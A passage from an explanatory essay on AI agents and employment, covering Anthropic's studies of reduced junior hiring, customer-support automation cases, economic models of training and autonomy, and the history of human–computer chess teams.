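Engineers don't have time to check everything their agents produce, so they have to check samples, summaries and test results, or have one agent review another. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent managing agents, which the researchers call "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22% in a year. One engineer set up an agent to sort requests from the other agents. Hochstein, a software engineer, points out that agents are poor at signaling urgency because they ask for trivial and serious things in the same tone. Hochstein also notes that the researchers never ask whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

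#### Fewer junior engineers

Junior staff made up 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 and 9% by mid-2026. Their share of all technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. The junior share of hires in other departments hardly changed.

These figures are shares, not counts. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) stresses that the company tripled in size over the last year of the study and was still hiring more technical staff than before. Even so, the number of junior technical hires must have fallen unless total technical hiring at least tripled.

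AI is a plausible reason the company wanted experienced engineers. In April 2026, roughly one in three managers in machine learning said AI had reduced their hiring, as did about one in five in software. Managers also came to value judgment and the ability to work independently more than technical knowledge. Junior engineers mostly do well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to hand to an agent. But the company was growing fast and may have wanted experienced people for other reasons, which the study can't rule out.

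#### How far can one AI company stand for others?

Anthropic sells the product it is studying, and it published the results shortly before an expected stock market listing. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study came from "a company that wants to sell shares" and lacked an independent assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Anthropic hasn't released the underlying data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The company may exaggerate what agents can do because it sells them, but it has less reason to invent a decline in junior hiring, since that would be bad publicity.

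Even if every figure is right, few employers resemble Anthropic. Its staff get the newest models early, and much of their work is software, which they can test automatically. Because the company is growing, it can also find other work for people whose tasks disappear. A team that wrote short texts for its website began using AI for that work in spring 2026, then moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude. A company with flat sales might have laid them off. The study is evidence of what happens when an employer reorganizes around agents, but it is little help in predicting how soon others will.

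### What 58 client companies described

A second Anthropic study, *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), drew on interviews with people at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. (Tomlinson and colleagues' study of Copilot is also titled *Working with AI*.)

About two-thirds of the companies had hired fewer people because of AI, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site. Nine had cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Only two had automated jobs and laid off the people who did them. One start-up said it would need four times as many staff without AI.

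Employers got most of the gains. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly helped employees. Only 1% gave employees more rest. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend their spare ten hours a week walking the dog.

In *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, Faisal (2026) writes that the most valuable uses of AI involved reorganizing jobs. Some companies gave one person a whole process to run from start to finish. Others moved people to the work that now slowed everything else down, such as reviewing code, making sales and deciding strategy. A headline quotation in Cawley (2026) describes the approach as shifting people's jobs toward "the tasks that AI can’t yet accomplish". A job built this way is secure only until AI can do those tasks, which may happen with the next model.

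The researchers chose companies for variety, so two-thirds of this sample doesn't mean two-thirds of US employers. All the companies in the sample had bought Claude, and it would leave out those that tried AI and gave up on it. Still, US payroll data also show slower hiring with few layoffs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

### Customer support as a test case

Customer support is a good place to look for a shift from coaching to automation, because the same AI that suggests replies to support workers can send them directly to customers if the company allows it.

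Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further and faster than most in handing work to AI. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, equal to the work of 700 full-time support workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had led to "lower quality", and that the company was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. But Klarna kept the AI, and later that year it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees.

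Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course more completely. It announced 45 job cuts in mid-2025 after introducing an AI voice bot, then withdrew them in August with an apology. Its workers' union said that calls had been increasing and team leaders were having to answer them. Salesforce, a US software company, has not reversed its cuts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 while AI agents took on about half of customer conversations. It moved some of those people to other jobs.

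These are companies' own accounts, and Salesforce sells the kind of agent it was praising. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed a broader group of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025. Only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, and 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. In 2026, Anthropic's clients took work away from contractors, including customer service. Faisal reports that offshore contractors lost the most. This matters for the best evidence on AI coaching, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, because most of the support workers it covered were in the Philippines.

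Companies that reversed course seem to have cut back and slowed their automation without ending it. AI now commonly answers routine questions while people handle the rest, often with suggested replies. If that continues, the people who stay will do harder work. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, fewer people will qualify for it, and those who do may earn more. New recruits will also have fewer easy chats to learn from.

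### Who gains when AI can work alone?

According to the economic model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), whether people should want AI to stay an advisor depends on how much they know. In the model, less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt problems, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help when workers get stuck. An autonomous AI can fill either role, but a non-autonomous AI can only help a person who is doing the work.

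An invented example shows how the result arises. Each worker attempts one problem a day, and a solved problem is worth $100. A typical worker can solve 60% of problems and asks an expert about the other 40%. The expert can answer four questions a day, which is enough to support ten workers. Together they solve 95% of the problems, worth an average of $95 a day per worker. If each worker earns $78 a day, the expert keeps 10 × ($95 − $78) = $170.

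Now add an AI that can solve 80% of problems, and assume that computing power is plentiful.

- If the AI can only advise, it has no other use, so competition makes it nearly free. A worker who consults it solves 80% of problems and can earn $80. An expert who wants to hire that worker has to match this, and keeps at most 10 × ($95 − $80) = $150.
- If the AI can also work alone, it earns $80 a day by itself, so that is what it costs to rent. An expert can now supervise 20 AI agents instead of ten people, because each agent asks for help half as often. The expert keeps 20 × ($95 − $80) = $300. A worker can still consult the AI, but now has to pay for a tenth of its day, and earns $80 − $8 = $72.

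| Daily earnings (invented numbers) | No AI | AI can only advise | AI can also work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable worker | $78 | $80 | $72 |
| Expert | $170 | $150 | $300 |

Ide and Talamàs's main result is that non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Total output is higher with autonomous AI because it also solves problems that no person would have got to. A law that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore protect less skilled workers but lower total output.

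The model helps to explain why studies of AI at work seem to contradict each other. AI-suggested replies helped the weakest support workers most and the best ones hardly at all. At Anthropic, where AI agents work alone, managers hire fewer juniors and want experienced people to supervise the agents. The model fits both patterns, but it treats what people know as fixed, so it leaves out how beginners become experts.

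### Where will the next experts come from?

Trainees often do simple work in exchange for training. A junior lawyer spends long hours reviewing documents, which the firm bills to clients, and gradually learns the profession. If AI reviews the documents, the firm loses its reason to take on the junior. The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo examined this exchange in *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017) and have since extended their analysis to AI.

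Their starting point is that trainees have no money to pay for training up front, and can leave at any time with what they have learned. An expert who teaches everything in the first month will lose the trainee in the second. So the expert teaches slowly, and keeps what the trainee produces in the meantime. Let a fully trained person's output be 1 a year, *r* the interest rate and *T* the length of the training. A trainee will stay only if the reward for finishing is worth at least as much as leaving now, which limits their output at time *t* to

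*x*(*t*) = *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. In today's money, the expert collects *T* × *e*^(−*rT*) in total. This is largest when *T* = 1/*r*. At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years and starts with the trainee producing 1/*e*, or about 37%, of an expert's output. The expert's total return is 1/(*re*), or about 3.7 years of an expert's output.

A simple extension shows what AI can do to this bargain. Suppose AI cheaply does everything that a person with output *a* could do, and raises a trained expert's output from 1 to *b*. The trainee is now worth only what they add beyond the AI, so the expert's return becomes

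(*b* − *a*) / (*re*).

If AI does half of an expert's work alone (*a* = 0.5) and doesn't help experts (*b* = 1), the return falls from 3.7 to 1.8 years of output. If the expert gives up two years of output to teach, training is worthwhile before AI but not after. But if AI also makes experts 50% more productive (*b* = 1.5), the return goes back to 3.7. The output given up to teach also rises, to three years, but training is worthwhile again. Apprenticeships are therefore most at risk where AI replaces beginners without making experts much more productive.

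*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that Garicano and Rayo consider only one expert and one novice. In a whole economy, technology also changes which novices learn from which experts, and therefore how much expertise the next generation has. The paper also describes work by Friebel and colleagues in which AI leads firms to freeze junior hiring, and the balance between junior and senior staff then fluctuates.

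A single employer has little reason to prevent this, because it can hire senior workers trained elsewhere. Anthropic offers its staff shares, moves them to new jobs and tracks which jobs are at risk, but Wilmers and colleagues say of these measures that "none directly address the slowdown in junior hires". Informal teaching is weakening as well. One senior engineer in Anthropic's 2025 survey said that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often because they asked Claude first.

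A shortage of experts isn't certain. If agents can do a senior engineer's job before today's seniors retire, the lack of junior engineers will matter less to employers, though it will matter just as much to the people who couldn't get those junior jobs. An employer that relies on this is betting on the pace of AI progress over decades, and if it is wrong, it would find out too late to train replacements.

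#### Could AI trainers fill the gap?

AI can reduce the output an expert loses by teaching. In the example, if an AI trainer did half the teaching, the expert would lose one year of output instead of two, and a return of 1.8 would be enough. The trials in surgery and sales suggest this is realistic for skills that software can measure.

Paying for the trainee's time is harder. Clients paid for document review, which also taught junior lawyers something. Practice on simulated cases may teach more per hour, but no client pays for it. Someone else has to, as governments do for doctors' hospital training and student pilots do for their own lessons. Even a perfect AI trainer wouldn't provide that money, and it couldn't make an employer hire the trainee afterwards.

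Simulated practice also works best when somebody knows the right answer, but the judgment managers now say they want is partly about problems with no agreed answer. People learn that judgment by living with the results of their decisions. *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2026), a conceptual paper on training people against AI, suggests that training is complete when the learner finds tasks they can solve and the AI can't. That standard will become harder to reach as models improve.

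At one law firm in the client study, AI now drafts some legal documents, and junior lawyers review the drafts with senior lawyers, Huxiu reports. This keeps the juniors in contact with an expert and lets them practice reviewing, which is the skill they will need. But Shen and Tamkin's programmers became worse at finding errors when AI had written the code, so juniors may also have to write some drafts themselves before they can judge one.

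### What happened to human–computer chess teams

Chess went through the same change earlier, and people often cite it as proof that humans and machines work best together. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, organized the first major match between human–computer teams the next year. He played Veselin Topalov, whom he had just beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess. With a computer on each side, they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the machine canceled out his advantage in calculation. The computer made the stronger player's skill less scarce, much as AI did with the skills of the best support workers.

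A 2005 online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Teams of a strong player and an ordinary computer beat the best chess machines. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers, who weren't strong players but were good at steering the programs and comparing their suggestions. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than either a strong player or a strong computer. In 2005, then, teams of people and computers met the standard of team complementarity, which is that the team does better than either would alone.

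The teams' clear advantage lasted perhaps 10 to 15 years after computers caught up with the world champion. Programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled the best of them in a game at normal speed would usually make the play worse. The best remaining place for human input is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use computers. Nearly all of its top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to show that a person adds anything.

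Chess is an extreme case because the rules never change, both sides see the whole board and a computer can practice against itself millions of times. A support worker or a mechanic has information the software lacks, and nobody can replay a customer complaint a million times to see which reply works. So teams of people and AI should last longer in most jobs than they did in chess. But in those jobs too, as the AI becomes more accurate, the person has to be right in a growing share of disagreements to improve on it.

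In chess, AI has remained a trainer even though it now plays better than people. Professionals still prepare with programs that would beat them every time, but those programs have not replaced them in human-only tournaments, because audiences want to watch people play.

### How long could supporting roles last?

#### Liability

Companies remain responsible for what their AI does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Where a mistake could kill someone, the law often requires a licensed person to approve the decision.

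Liability is a reason to keep people involved, but it does more to preserve human sign-off than the skill needed to check the work. Someone who approves 400 hours of agent output a week isn't really checking it. Insurers and regulators could also accept an AI with a better safety record than people have. Liability seems likely to slow automation by years in medicine or aviation, and by much less in marketing.

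#### Local knowledge

Workers know things that nobody has typed into a computer. The radiologists had the patient's history, and the Kenyan shopkeepers knew their customers. Engineers in Anthropic's 2025 survey said they did some jobs themselves because explaining to the AI how their team's code worked would have taken longer than the job.

Employers can reduce the advantage of local knowledge by recording more. Some of Anthropic's agents now read employees' email and calendars, and its researchers describe unrecorded meetings and private messages as "discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Local knowledge is therefore a lasting advantage mainly when it depends on things that are hard to record, such as the noise an engine makes or a customer's expression.

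#### Customers' preferences

Some customers want to deal with a person. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their main worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. This is partly a complaint about bad chatbots and might fade as AI improves. The preference is probably stronger where human contact is part of what people are buying, as in therapy, teaching young children or live sports.

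#### Comparative advantage and bottlenecks

Economists offer a more general reason for people to keep some of the work even when AI is better at all of it. Suppose that in an hour an AI agent can write 20 reports or answer 10 calls, while a person can write one report or answer two calls. The agent is better at both, but in the time it takes to answer a call, it could write two reports, while the person could write only half of one. It therefore makes sense for the person to take calls while the agent writes.

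This argument implies that people will have useful work to do, but the work may pay very little. If an hour of the agent's time costs $5 and a call takes it six minutes, each call costs 50 cents, so a person who answers two calls an hour can't earn more than $1. People will keep good wages only if computing power stays scarce enough to make the agent's time expensive.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a related argument about bottlenecks, which Fortune (2026) describes. If AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and get ten times as much done. In general, if AI instantly does a share *s* of the work, a person's output can rise by a factor of

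1 / (1 − *s*).

If AI does 95% of a job, a worker who does only the rest can produce 20 times as much, and at 99%, 100 times as much. Each improvement in the AI makes the worker more productive until the AI does the whole job and the employer no longer needs them. A worker's value could therefore rise for years and then quickly disappear. Even before then, employers will need as many workers only if customers want ten or a hundred times as much. Amodei seems to have become less confident in this argument, and said a month later that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

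In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about a subject succeeded more often when directing an agent, but experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. If that holds elsewhere, employers will need people who understand the work, but perhaps not many who have mastered it.

#### Slow adoption

Employers' slow adoption of AI can delay a change in its role but doesn't prevent it. LLMs could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, according to Anthropic's research on labor market impacts. Across all jobs, people use Claude for a smaller set of tasks than LLMs could help with. Legal limits, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems and the need for human oversight could keep that gap open for years, according to City AM. But an Anthropic policy paper takes seriously the possibility that AI becomes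 "a general substitute for human labor".

The advisor role looks the most temporary, because an AI whose advice is nearly always right can usually act on it too, and a worker who just passes the advice along adds only delay. Coaching and training depend less on the worker being better than the AI. They last as long as someone wants a person to have the skill, whether to take over when the system fails, to meet a legal requirement, or to satisfy customers who pay to see a person do the work.
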